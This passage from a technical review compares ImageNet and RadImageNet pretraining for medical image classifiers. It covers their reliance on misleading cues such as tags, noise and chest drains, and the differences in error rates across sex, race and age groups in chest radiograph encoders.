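| Target task | Cues | Training and validation images | Test images | Share with the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung mass, chest radiographs | Tag, smoothing, noise | 248 | 83 | 30% |
| Lung mass, chest CT slices | Tag, smoothing, noise | 500 | 1,710 | 50% |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), chest radiographs | Gender | 400 | 400 | 50% |

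During training, each positive image had the cue with a probability of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. The group then tested every network twice. The ordinary test images followed the same pattern as the training images. In the reversed test, every negative image had the cue, so a network that had learned to treat the cue as a sign of disease would give high scores to those images.

### The results on CT and for gender

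On the ordinary test, ImageNet and RadImageNet networks had similar AUROCs, which rose as the cue became more common in training. On the reversed test, both did worse as the cue became more common, but ImageNet networks usually dropped further.

The clearest figures are for CT. With the tag, the AUROC on the reversed test fell from 0.84 to 0.02 for ImageNet and to 0.22 for RadImageNet. With smoothing, it fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for ImageNet and from 0.83 to 0.60 for RadImageNet. These figures are for ResNet50, and the group reports similar results for InceptionV3, Inception-ResNet-v2 and DenseNet121.

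Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC of 0.02 means that in 98 of every 100 pairs of one image with a mass and one without, the network ranks the image without a mass higher. To be wrong so consistently, it must have learned to detect something reliably, and here that was the tag.

A simple model shows how much weight the cue must have had. Suppose a mass raises a network's score by d on average, the cue raises it by w, and the rest of the score varies normally with a standard deviation of 1. If every positive image in the ordinary test has the cue, and only the negative images have it in the reversed test, then:

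ordinary AUROC = Φ((d + w) / √2)

reversed AUROC = Φ((d − w) / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If a network has an AUROC of 0.84 when it ignores the cue, a reversed AUROC of 0.02 means that the tag counts for about 3.1 times as much as the mass. For RadImageNet's 0.22, the ratio is about 1.8. Both networks would score above 0.99 on the ordinary test, so their scores there would barely differ. The model assumes that the cue doesn't stop the network from learning about the mass, which may not be true.

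With the tag, RadImageNet did better than ImageNet but still very badly. Its network ranked most pairs wrongly and would be unusable if the tags changed sides. The smoothing result is stronger because RadImageNet's AUROC stayed above 0.5, which in this model means that the mass still affected the ranking more than the cue did.

Before any smoothing appeared in training, the ImageNet network's AUROC on the reversed smoothing test was already 0.70, compared with 0.84 on the test with tags. This is most likely because smoothing the negative test images disturbed the network's predictions, even though it had never learned to use smoothing as a cue.

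Gender is the most realistic of the four cues because it varies naturally between patients instead of being the same pattern on every image. RadImageNet's advantage was smaller here, averaging 0.12 across the runs in which at least 10% of positive training images had the cue, although the article's wording could also mean that the advantage was 0.12 smaller than with the other cues. The P values were between .008 and .032. With five results per source, a permutation test can't give a P value much below .008, so at least one of these comparisons was about as clear as the design allowed. The experiment doesn't show whether pretraining changes a classifier's error rates for women and men in ordinary data.

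### The exception for noise on radiographs

On chest radiographs with noise as the cue, both sets of weights failed to a similar degree. On CT, RadImageNet was again more robust.

Juodelyte and colleagues link this to the lack of radiographs in RadImageNet. Photon noise varies independently from pixel to pixel on a radiograph, whereas it produces streaks on CT. A network pretrained on CT, MRI and ultrasound might never have learned to ignore the noise in radiographs.

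The group then made the noise on CT vary independently from pixel to pixel too. CT images already contain noise, so the cue was now the amount of noise rather than its presence. They ran a matching test on radiographs, adding stronger noise to one class than to the other. Models with either set of weights relied less on this subtler cue, but RadImageNet was still more robust than ImageNet on CT and no better on radiographs.

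This fits the group's explanation, but the lack of radiographs in RadImageNet can't be the only factor, since RadImageNet was more robust to tags and smoothing on radiographs. A direct test would be to add radiographs to RadImageNet, pretrain again and repeat the noise experiment.

An experiment on photographs gives some indirect support. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a ResNet18 learned to tell dogs from cats using training images in which the animal's colour also predicted the answer. It relied mainly on colour when it started from random weights, but relied more on the animal itself when it started from ImageNet weights, which were learned from images that included many dogs and cats. If the same applies to scans, pretraining protects best against misleading cues when the source dataset contains the same kinds of images and findings as the target task. That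 would favour pretraining on radiographs over RadImageNet for the hospital.

### Fine detail as an explanation

Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues (2024) tested a different explanation in *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging*. They suspected that ImageNet networks pick up noise and smoothing because these networks respond more to fine detail. They pretrained ResNet50 on each source dataset themselves, so faulty downloaded weights can't explain their results. They then fine-tuned it on 375 CT images with noise as the cue and 375 knee MRI images with smoothing as the cue. RadImageNet pretraining was again more robust to both cues, while the two sources did about equally well on ordinary test images.

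To measure what each network responded to, the group calculated how much its error would change if each pixel changed slightly. They split the resulting map, X, into waves and added up the strength of all waves of the same fineness, whatever their direction:

P(ω) = ∫ |F(X)(ω cos φ, ω sin φ)| dφ, for φ from 0 to 2π

F is the Fourier transform, which does the splitting, and ω is the frequency, which is higher for finer waves. ImageNet networks were more sensitive to medium and fine detail, where most of the added noise and smoothing lay, while RadImageNet networks were more sensitive to coarse structure. This difference largely remained after fine-tuning and is consistent with the blurrier first-layer filters that the 2023 study found in RadImageNet networks.

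The group then adjusted RadImageNet's images so that fine detail was as strong as coarse detail, and the network pretrained on them lost its robustness. They also removed the fine detail from ImageNet's photographs, and the network pretrained on those was at least as robust as the original RadImageNet network.

For these two cues, the protection seems to come from how coarse the pretraining images are, and photographs can provide it too. The second change affected more than coarseness, because the blurred photographs no longer showed the differences between similar categories and the group had to merge ImageNet's 1,000 categories into three. A network that is robust because it ignores fine detail might also miss small lesions.

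Lu and colleagues didn't test tags, gender or radiographs. The smaller advantage with gender does fit their explanation, which gives no reason to expect a RadImageNet network to miss coarse differences such as body shape. The result for noise on radiographs is harder to explain this way, because RadImageNet networks should have been less sensitive to the noise's fine grain.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

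Three of the four cues in *Source Matters* were artificial, and each looked much the same on every image, whereas real cues vary more. At a new hospital, a cue is also more likely to weaken or disappear than to switch completely to the healthy patients. The reversed test detects reliance on a cue well, but an AUROC of 0.02 doesn't predict how a classifier would perform elsewhere.

The lung mass test on radiographs was also very small, with about 25 positive images among the 83. The CT results deserve more weight, but CT is one of RadImageNet's own image types, so they are less informative about the hospital's radiographs.

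RadImageNet networks trained for about twice as many epochs as ImageNet networks at the same low learning rate, so they may have learned everything more slowly, including the cue. But the extra epochs also gave them more time to learn the cue. The difference in training length could also be a result of the cue, since a network that finds an easy cue early soon stops improving. Comparing the networks once they had fitted the training images equally well would help to distinguish these explanations.

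On the lung mass radiographs, 70% of which were negative, networks that started from random weights tended to call every image negative. Their reversed AUROC hardly changed as the cue became more common, which made them appear robust, but they hadn't learned to find the mass either. On the balanced CT task, networks that started from random weights deteriorated about as much as those pretrained on ImageNet. This suggests that RadImageNet gave some protection on CT, rather than that ImageNet made the networks more vulnerable.

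### Transformers and encoders pretrained on radiographs

Juodelyte and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. They expected vision transformers to behave similarly, because transformers reuse pretrained features even more. Later studies of transformers and misleading cues have mostly examined one kind of pretraining at a time, so they don't compare medical with natural-image pretraining.

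*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examines transformers pretrained on photographs. An attention head is a part of a transformer that computes how much weight each image patch gets. In one model, a head gave the top-left corner of the image, where hospitals often print text, more than twice as much weight as the centre in 62% of 200 radiographs from a COVID-19 collection and 79% of 200 images from ChestX-ray14. When the researchers replaced the corner with realistic texture, the head gave the lungs about 1.5 times as much weight as before in the affected images and the same weight in the others. Two other transformers had similar heads.

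Fine-tuning all layers on radiographs didn't remove this behaviour. The head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 images where it had done so before.

Yet the text seemed to have little effect on diagnoses. When the researchers switched off the head in a fine-tuned classifier, 5% of its predictions changed, about equally often in affected and unaffected images. Switching off three suspicious heads changed 10%, again with no clear difference between the groups. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other heads carry the same information. The classifier may also barely use the text, and their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A test like the one in *Source Matters*, which moves the cue and measures the diagnoses, would be more informative.

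Pretraining on radiographs doesn't prevent shortcuts either. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examines pneumothorax detection, where the misleading cue is the chest drain that doctors often use to treat the condition. The researchers trained a linear layer on frozen RAD-DINO features from 1,152 CheXpert radiographs, half showing both a pneumothorax and a drain and half showing neither. The test set had 25 patients for each of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain.

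The classifier was right only 33.3% of the time on the worst of the four combinations, compared with 56.0% after training on a balanced mix of all four. RAD-DINO's features clearly didn't make the classifier rely on the disease rather than the drain. But the task was hard even with balanced training, and in a group of 25 test images, a single image changes accuracy by 4 percentage points. The experiment also didn't include an ImageNet encoder, which might have done worse.

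Chest drains also seem to affect encoders that learn from radiographs and text. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six of them without further training. Five detected pneumothorax better when the affected patients had drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted version of AUPRC. Some of this gap could arise because pneumothorax may not be equally visible in patients with and without drains.

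MedCLIP, one of the six, showed a much smaller difference when Pedersen and colleagues froze its ResNet50 encoder and trained a new last layer on ChestX-ray14. The AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. For comparison, they cite a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a DenseNet121 reached 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without.

The smaller gap should not be credited to MedCLIP's medical pretraining, because the two studies used different networks and training. Pedersen and colleagues also appear to have divided the images without pneumothorax by drain status. If so, each AUROC compares only images with the same drain status, and relying on drains would not raise a classifier's AUROC in either group. The drain labels were unreliable too. The researchers inspected five images and found drains in three that software had labelled as having none.

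Fel and colleagues also tried to correct the RAD-DINO classifier without changing its pretraining. Using 600 other radiographs labelled for drains, they subtracted the average features of images without a drain from those of images with one, which gave a direction in the feature space that represents the drain. They then retrained the classifier with a penalty for making its score depend on that direction. This closed most of the gap to balanced training, even though the drain still predicted every label in the training set. A hospital that knows which cue is misleading could use the same method with a frozen encoder from any source.

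## Whether the choice of pretraining changes errors across patient groups

A radiograph contains traces of the patient's sex, age and race, and a classifier that responds to them may make more mistakes for some patients than for others. Juodelyte and colleagues used gender as an artificial training cue, but that experiment didn't measure these differences in ordinary data. No published study seems to have compared RadImageNet and ImageNet weights by patient group, so the evidence comes from other encoders, mostly pretrained on chest radiographs or photographs.

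### A radiograph encoder with uneven results

In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) compared a chest radiograph encoder built by Sellergren and colleagues with a DenseNet121 that started from ImageNet weights. Sellergren's group had pretrained the encoder on photographs and then on more than 800,000 radiographs from India and the United States, teaching it to separate normal from abnormal images. The comparison used 127,118 CheXpert radiographs from 42,884 patients, with 38,240 of the images used for testing.

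They first looked for differences between patient groups in the encoders' features, using principal component analysis to find the directions in which the features vary most. The first three directions also separated healthy patients from sick ones. Along each of them, they compared women with men and each pair of racial groups (Asian, Black and White), for a total of 12 comparisons. Ten differences were significant for the radiograph encoder and four for the DenseNet121.

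A difference in features doesn't have to cause errors, so Glocker and colleagues also trained three classifiers on the encoder's features and measured how well they detected disease in each group. Their main measure was Youden's J:

J = sensitivity − false positive rate

The researchers set each classifier's threshold to give a false positive rate of 20% over all patients. For the classifiers built on the radiograph encoder, J for the label "no finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the same classifier's average over all groups. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), J was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. The DenseNet121's results were more even across groups and better overall. The researchers concluded that the radiograph encoder may be unsafe for clinical use.

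This comparison is seriously confounded because fine-tuning on CheXpert updated all of the DenseNet121's weights, while the radiograph encoder stayed frozen. Sellergren's team didn't release the encoder's weights, so outside researchers could only send in images and receive features. Fine-tuning for disease probably pushed other information out of the DenseNet121's features. The first three directions in those features accounted for more than 53% of the variation, compared with 37% for the radiograph encoder.

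Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the encoder may explain part of the gap. They also note that more than 700,000 of its pretraining radiographs came from India, which may have contributed to the racial differences, but they had too little information about the data to check.

### Fine-tuning every encoder

Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023), in *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, avoided this confound by fine-tuning every layer of six encoders. They used the same CheXpert images and split as Glocker's group. They mainly compared four vision transformers of equal size, two pretrained on ImageNet and two on chest radiographs. Each pair included one model trained to fill in hidden parts of images and one trained to tell images apart.

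Pretraining on radiographs gave a higher mean AUROC over 14 labels than pretraining on photographs, but also a larger AUROC gap between the best and worst groups, both by sex and by race. The encoders pretrained on radiographs tended to do better on White and Asian patients, while those pretrained on photographs tended to do better on Black patients. All the encoders did worse on women than on men. Fine-tuning on a balanced set of patients narrowed the gaps but didn't close them.

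This is the closest substitute for a comparison of RadImageNet with ImageNet, and in it pretraining on photographs was fairer, though the gaps were small. The table shows results in AUROC points for the encoder that fills in hidden parts of an image, after pretraining on different radiograph collections.

| Pretraining radiographs | Mean AUROC | Gap by sex | Gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 79.97 | 1.58 | 3.09 |
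| CheXpert | 80.98 | 1.49 | 2.85 |
| Both | 81.38 | 1.29 | 2.82 |

The race gap fell by only 0.03 points between the last two rows, but Khan and colleagues read the results as evidence that more pretraining data makes a model fairer. A gap between the best and worst groups can't be negative, so random error alone makes it positive. Only about 7% of the CheXpert sample was Black, so the AUROC for that group is less precise than for the others.

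In *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification*, Sun, Zou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several encoders that had learned from images and text, and they too found that the most accurate model performed least evenly across patient groups. That model, a transformer version of MedCLIP pretrained on radiographs, had an accuracy of 59.6% and the largest gap in F1 score between women and men (12.6 points). Full fine-tuning widened the gaps for most of the encoders, so it doesn't reliably remove bias. But the test set had only about 240 images, roughly ten for each disease in each combination of sex and age group, so a handful of images could have produced these differences.

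### Equal ranking with different error rates

Two groups can have the same AUROC but different error rates. Suppose the hospital in the example tests its pneumonia classifier on nine patients from each of two groups, and each score in group B is 0.2 lower than the corresponding score in group A.

| | Scores with pneumonia | Scores without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.95, 0.85, 0.65, 0.45 | 0.75, 0.55, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 |
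| Group B | 0.75, 0.65, 0.45, 0.25 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 |

In each group, the patient with pneumonia scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so both AUROCs are 0.85. However, the errors differ between the groups at a shared threshold of 0.5.

| | Sensitivity | False positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0.35 |
| Group B | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0.30 |

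Group B has fewer false alarms but more missed pneumonia. If the hospital lowered the threshold for group B to 0.3, both groups would have a sensitivity of 75% and a false positive rate of 40%. The hospital would not need to retrain the classifier, because it already ranks patients equally well within each group.

A gap is harder to fix when the model ranks patients less accurately in one group. If group B's AUROC were 0.70, changing its threshold could not reproduce every combination of sensitivity and false-positive rate on group A's curve. The hospital would need a better model, better images or more training data for group B.

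J differs between the two groups here even though their rankings are identical, so the shared threshold could have caused some of the drops in J that Glocker and colleagues measured. The threshold can't explain all of their results, because the radiograph encoder's AUROCs also varied more between groups than the DenseNet121's did.

### 117 classifiers in two hospitals

Lotfinia and colleagues tested how often each kind of difference occurs. They used the frozen features of nine public encoders, three medical and six general, and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's features for each of 13 findings, giving 117 classifiers. Each classifier used one threshold for all patients, set to flag 80% of the validation images that had the finding.

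For each classifier, they measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest values. To find how large a gap chance would produce, they drew patients at random 1,000 times, with replacement, and always included all of a patient's images. If mⱼ is the value for group j in the full test set and m*ⱼ is its value in one random draw, the gap due to chance is:

chance gap = max(m*ⱼ − mⱼ) − min(m*ⱼ − mⱼ)

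Subtracting mⱼ removes any real difference between the groups, leaving the variation from drawing different patients. An observed gap counted as significant if few of these chance gaps were as large, after correcting for the number of classifiers tested.

The table shows the race gaps within the Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR) and within Stanford (CheXpert). AUROC gaps are in points, and false positive gaps are per 100 radiographs without the finding.

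| Race gap | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, median gap | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| AUROC, median gap expected by chance | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| AUROC, classifiers with a significant gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| False positives, median gap | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| False positives, median gap expected by chance | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| False positives, classifiers with a significant gap | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |

In Boston, the typical classifier gave the racial group with the most false positives about 12 more per 100 than the group with the fewest. At Stanford, the difference was about 6. The AUROC gaps were close to what chance would produce, especially at Stanford.

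At Stanford, random variation alone gave a race gap of about 3.3 AUROC points for a typical finding, and the race gaps that Khan and colleagues list in the earlier comparison of fine-tuned encoders are about 3 points. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because averaging over 14 labels should make the gaps in that comparison less noisy. Still, a difference of a few tenths of a point between two encoders could easily be noise.

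### More false alarms and fewer missed findings

If a shift in scores causes the gaps, the group with the fewest false positives should also have the most missed findings, as group B did in the example. In MIMIC-CXR, the racial group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 classifiers, compared with about 29 expected if the two were unrelated. Hispanic or Latino patients most often had the lowest rates there. At Stanford, where the comparison didn't include Hispanic or Latino patients, Black patients most often did.

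The figures for MIMIC-CXR patients under 40 fit a shift closely. The typical classifier flagged 50% of findings and 13% of images without the finding for Hispanic or Latino patients. For White patients, it flagged 70% and 28%. If scores in each group follow normal curves of equal width, these rates give the distance between the two curves and the AUROC:

d = Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) − Φ⁻¹(false positive rate)

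AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the area under the normal curve into a number of standard deviations. The distance is 1.13 for Hispanic or Latino patients and 1.11 for White patients, so the AUROCs are about 0.79 and 0.78. The classifiers rank patients almost equally well in both groups, but White patients' scores are about half a standard deviation higher. This calculation is rough because each rate is a median over 117 classifiers.

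The evidence is weaker for missed findings than for false alarms. Race differences in sensitivity were not significant at either hospital, perhaps because sensitivity is measured only on images that show a given finding, and these are the minority. The link between the two error rates was also weaker at Stanford, where the same group had the lowest rate of both errors in 48 classifiers, compared with 39 expected.

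The shift could have several causes. For example, more of one group's images without pneumonia may come from patients with other lung diseases, and those images might get higher scores. Age and the direction of the X-ray beam explain only part of the gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age, at the same hospital and with the same beam direction, the race gap in false positives was still significant in 88 of the 117 classifiers.

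Results for sex were similar. In four of the five datasets, no classifier's AUROC differed significantly between women and men. In PadChest, 8 of 54 classifiers showed a significant difference. Seven of these detected an enlarged heart, and their AUROCs were 2.3 to 3.6 points higher for women. False positive rates differed significantly between the sexes for 93 of 117 classifiers in MIMIC-CXR and 55 of 117 in CheXpert, but for none of the 54 tested on ChestX-ray14.

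### What these tests could miss

A classifier may perform differently across groups even when the gap is not statistically significant. Even before correction for multiple tests, a typical classifier's race gap had to reach 8.2 AUROC points in MIMIC-CXR and 6.5 at Stanford to be significant. The differences between starting weights reported in earlier sections were often much smaller.

Lotfinia and colleagues also checked their method's power to detect differences between groups. They shuffled the race labels between patients, then added random noise to the smallest group's scores so that the classifier ranked that group's images less well. The tests found a difference 64% of the time when the noise produced a typical AUROC gap of 7.8 points, but only 25% of the time when the gap was 4.2 points. A moderate ranking difference between racial groups could therefore have gone undetected in many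 of these classifiers.

The other main limit is that every encoder stayed frozen. The hospital may fine-tune all of the encoder's weights on its 2,000 radiographs, which could increase or reduce group differences. Khan and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuned models suggests that radiograph pretraining could still affect the ranking, but it didn't use a test that accounts for chance in this way.

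The main result for race did not change when RAD-DINO and the other encoder whose pretraining data overlapped with the test images were left out. None of the remaining 91 classifiers had a significant race gap in AUROC, but 89 still had a significant race gap in false positives within hospitals.

### Changing the pretraining data and method

Lotfinia and colleagues then repeated the tests on the 22 encoders they had pretrained themselves. They trained some on diagnostic labels, some on images alone, and some on radiographs paired with reports. They also varied the racial mix of the patients and the wording of the reports, and added an untrained encoder with random weights. The table gives the average race gap within the two hospitals, in false positives per 100 radiographs without the finding.

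| Encoders | Median gap | Classifiers with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nine public encoders | 9.2 | 114 of 117 |
| Pretrained on the natural mix of patients | 8.9 | 146 of 156 |
| Pretrained on a race-balanced mix | 9.6 | 75 of 78 |
| Reports with race, sex and age removed | 9.2 | 25 of 26 |
| Reports with race, sex and age added | 10.2 | 26 of 26 |
| Random weights | 9.3 | 13 of 13 |

The encoder with random weights can't have learned a bias in pretraining, yet its classifier had a gap of this size. The images, the labels and the training of the final classifier are therefore enough to produce one.

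Balancing the pretraining data by race didn't help either. The group cut each of five racial categories to 5,576 radiographs, leaving about 28,000 of the original 180,300. A balanced dataset of the original size might have done better, although the result gives little reason to expect a large improvement.

The pretraining method affected the size of the race gap in false positives. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared encoders that differed only in method, this gap changed significantly in 19 to 30 of the 52 pairs, depending on which two methods they compared. The typical change was 4.1 per 100, while repeating a method with different random seeds changed the gap by about 1.3. Encoders that learned from reports had the smaller gap in 51 of the 54 significant comparisons involving them.

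These comparisons combined patients from both hospitals, so differences between the hospitals could explain some of the change. The encoders that learned from reports also had an overall AUROC more than 4 points higher. A better classifier produces fewer false positives at a sensitivity of 80%, so its false positive rate can vary less between groups.

The same reasoning complicates the result for random weights. If that encoder's classifiers rank images less well, they have more false positives overall, and a smaller shift in scores between groups could produce the same gap. So pretraining might increase the shift even though the gap in false positives is about the same, but the error rate matters more to a patient than the shift does.

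### Encoding race and sex

Researchers often worry about how strongly an encoder represents race and sex, because a classifier can't use information that its features don't contain. Pretraining on natural images doesn't prevent an encoder from representing race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) reports that features an ImageNet-pretrained encoder extracted from chest radiographs could separate each racial group from the others with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.77.

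Pretraining on radiographs may strengthen this information. In *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model*, Singla, Koos and colleagues (2025) used each encoder to find the five images most similar to a given radiograph. With DINOv2, pretrained on photographs, 71.8% of these images came from patients of the same sex, compared with 80.8% for RAD-DINO, pretrained on radiographs. The group's own two radiograph encoders reached 83.5% and 88.0%, but the test images came from their pretraining collection. The test used only 80 starting images.

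Stronger encoding doesn't always mean larger performance gaps. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) kept RAD-DINO frozen and compared three ways of adapting it to eight labels in MIMIC-CXR. Two used RAD-DINO's whole-image output, one with a single layer and the other with a small network. The third used attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give different parts of the image, and took features from four of RAD-DINO's 12 layers.

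After training each version to recognise disease, the group tested how well its features could predict race. The last column below shows the AUROC for separating Black patients from the others.

| Adaptation | Pneumonia, AUROC | Race, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single layer | 0.791 | 0.893 |
| Small network | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Attention pooling | 0.855 | 0.946 |

Attention pooling was the most accurate on all eight labels and encoded race most strongly. It widened the gaps between groups for some labels and narrowed them for others. For pneumonia, the differences by race were consistently larger than with the single layer.

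The comparison between layers gave the clearest evidence that features that predict race better don't necessarily produce larger performance gaps between groups. Features from layers 2 to 5 predicted whether a patient was Black with an AUROC of 0.880, compared with 0.951 for layers 9 to 12, yet the early layers produced the largest gaps. Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure fairness separately for each diagnosis, because they can't infer it from overall accuracy or from how well the features predict race.

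Yang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in convolutional networks trained on MIMIC-CXR. They trained many versions with different settings, and those whose features better predicted sex, age and race also had larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age when predicting "No Finding", 0.71 for race when predicting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex when predicting pneumothorax.

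The two studies may disagree because Yang and colleagues measured errors at a threshold, while Gupta and colleagues measured only AUROC. A network could use race in a way that raises every score in one patient group, which would change that group's error rates but not its AUROC. Also, one team trained whole networks, while the other only adapted a frozen encoder. Neither study shows that stronger encoding causes unequal errors, because settings that strengthen it may change other things too.

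### Pretraining on synthetic radiographs

Generated images can also balance a source dataset without discarding most of it. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models with Finely-Controllable Synthetic Data*, trained an image generator on MIMIC-CXR radiographs and reports. The generator takes a description of the findings along with the patient's age, sex and race. They used it to make 565,154 chest radiographs, about 156,000 each for White, Black and Hispanic patients and 98,000 for Asian patients.

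They pretrained a classifier from random weights on these images, then fine-tuned it on about 66,000 real MIMIC-CXR radiographs. For comparison, they fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on the same real radiographs. Synthetic pretraining raised average AUROC on MIMIC-CXR from 0.772 to 0.798 and also improved results on four outside datasets.

The researchers measured fairness by the AUROC gap between the best and worst patient groups, and by the gap in how often the classifier labelled sick patients as healthy. Each group combines sex with either race or age. The table shows both gaps in percentage points.

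| Test dataset | Groups | AUROC gap, ImageNet | AUROC gap, synthetic | Missed-illness gap, ImageNet | Missed-illness gap, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Sex and race | 14.9 | 14.9 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| CheXpert | Sex and race | 5.1 | 3.8 | 12.3 | 9.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Sex and age | 11.0 | 10.4 | 61.4 | 51.9 |
| CheXpert | Sex and age | 11.4 | 8.5 | 43.4 | 34.6 |
| ChestX-ray14 | Sex and age | 21.0 | 16.8 | 34.9 | 26.9 |
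| PadChest | Sex and age | 29.5 | 31.5 | 60.3 | 49.0 |

With synthetic pretraining, the AUROC gap shrank by 16.0% on average outside MIMIC-CXR. On MIMIC-CXR, the gap by sex and race didn't change, even though the researchers had balanced the synthetic images on both. The gap grew on PadChest. On CheXpert, the 95% intervals for the gap by sex and race overlap heavily (2.7 to 7.5 points with ImageNet pretraining and 2.1 to 5.5 with synthetic pretraining).

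The gap in missed illness between patient groups shrank in every row, by 19.3% on average. On MIMIC-CXR, the gaps between sexes and between races shrank while the AUROC gaps did not change, so pretraining can change error rates at a threshold without making ranking accuracy more equal across groups.

This result is more hopeful than the one for race-balanced pretraining with real images. But the experiment doesn't show that balance was the reason, because the group didn't pretrain on an unbalanced set of synthetic images. The classifier might have improved because it saw half a million labelled radiographs before fine-tuning. A network that started from ImageNet weights and trained only on synthetic images had smaller gaps of this kind by sex and age than the classifier pretrained on them and then fine-tuned, but it also had a lower AUROC.

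The generated images may also represent some patients poorly. The group kept an image only if existing classifiers predicted the requested age, sex and race. It would have discarded a generated radiograph of a Black patient that the race classifier didn't classify as Black, so the balanced dataset may exaggerate the differences between races.

### Age and the pretraining population

Age is an exception to the pattern of classifiers ranking patients equally well across groups. Within hospitals, Lotfinia and colleagues found significant AUROC differences between age groups in 64 of the 117 classifiers, and differences in false positive rates in 116. Setting a different threshold for each age group would not be enough to make the 64 classifiers with AUROC differences work equally well for all ages.

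Error rates can differ greatly between patient groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined an encoder trained on radiographs and text, using 48 findings in PadChest. For 45 of the findings, the rate of missed findings differed by more than 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. For 31, it differed by more than 5 points between women and men.

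The age of the patients in the pretraining data can affect how errors differ across patient groups, at least in photographs of the retina. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models using two large fundus cohorts* compared two encoders with similar overall accuracy at detecting diabetic eye disease. One was pretrained on younger patients (about 28% under 40 and 4% over 70) and the other on older patients (1.5% under 40 and 52% over 70). When both encoders were frozen, the one pretrained on younger patients had an AUROC 7.3 points higher than the other for patients under 40 and 4.7 points lower for those over 70.

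This is direct evidence that pretraining can change the ranking within patient groups, which overall accuracy would not have shown. But in another retinal study, *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology*, accuracy gaps by age and sex were about the same across encoders, and the type of pretraining images made no systematic difference. An effect may appear only when the ages in two pretraining sets differ as much as they did in the first study.

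Without ages for RadImageNet's patients, a hospital can't tell in advance whether its own patients resemble them.

Some studies have found much smaller differences. *From Embeddings to Accuracy* trained five kinds of classifier on frozen features from MedImageInsight, a medical encoder. Average AUROC differed between women and men by at most 1.8%, and no difference by sex or age was significant, though results for pneumothorax varied considerably between age groups. In dermatology, *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) found that performance was more even across age and sex groups after self-supervised pretraining on medical images, but described the experiment as exploratory.

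### What a hospital should measure

The hospital should measure AUROC for each patient group, along with sensitivity and the false positive rate at the threshold it will use. If the AUROCs are similar but the error rates differ, it should check the threshold first. If the AUROC is clearly lower in one group, changing the threshold won't solve the problem.

A hospital group should do this on its own patients and report each site separately, because combining sites can create differences that don't exist within any one site. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all their chest datasets, 40 of the 117 classifiers had a significant race gap in AUROC, although none did within either hospital. All the Hispanic or Latino test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian ones from Stanford, so part of the apparent race gap was due to differences between the hospitals.

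Fairness results from one hospital can't substitute for testing at another. Yang and colleagues trained networks on MIMIC-CXR and checked whether the fairest ones on that dataset were also the fairest on outside data. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, networks that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair on the outside data. In three more, the relationship was only weakly positive.

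If it has enough patients, the hospital should also compare groups within age bands. AUROC differed significantly between patients with different types of health insurance in 59 of the 117 classifiers that Lotfinia and colleagues tested within hospitals. None of these differences remained significant when they compared patients of similar age.

The hospital should calculate uncertainty by resampling patients, keeping each patient's images together, because ten radiographs of one patient provide much less information than radiographs of ten patients. When Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled race labels at random, a test that treated every image as independent gave a P value below .05 for false positives 52% of the time. Resampling patients gave a P value below .05 only 5.2% of the time, close to the expected 5%.

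The groups also have to be large enough to detect a difference in error rates. Suppose the true false positive rates are 20% in one group and 32% in another, a gap like the typical one in Boston. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the hospital would need about 200 patients without pneumonia in each group. For a gap of 6 percentage points, like the one at Stanford, it would need nearly 800 in each group. The few hundred radiographs it holds back for testing would be too few for most comparisons by race, so it would have to collect more cases before or soon after it starts using the classifier.

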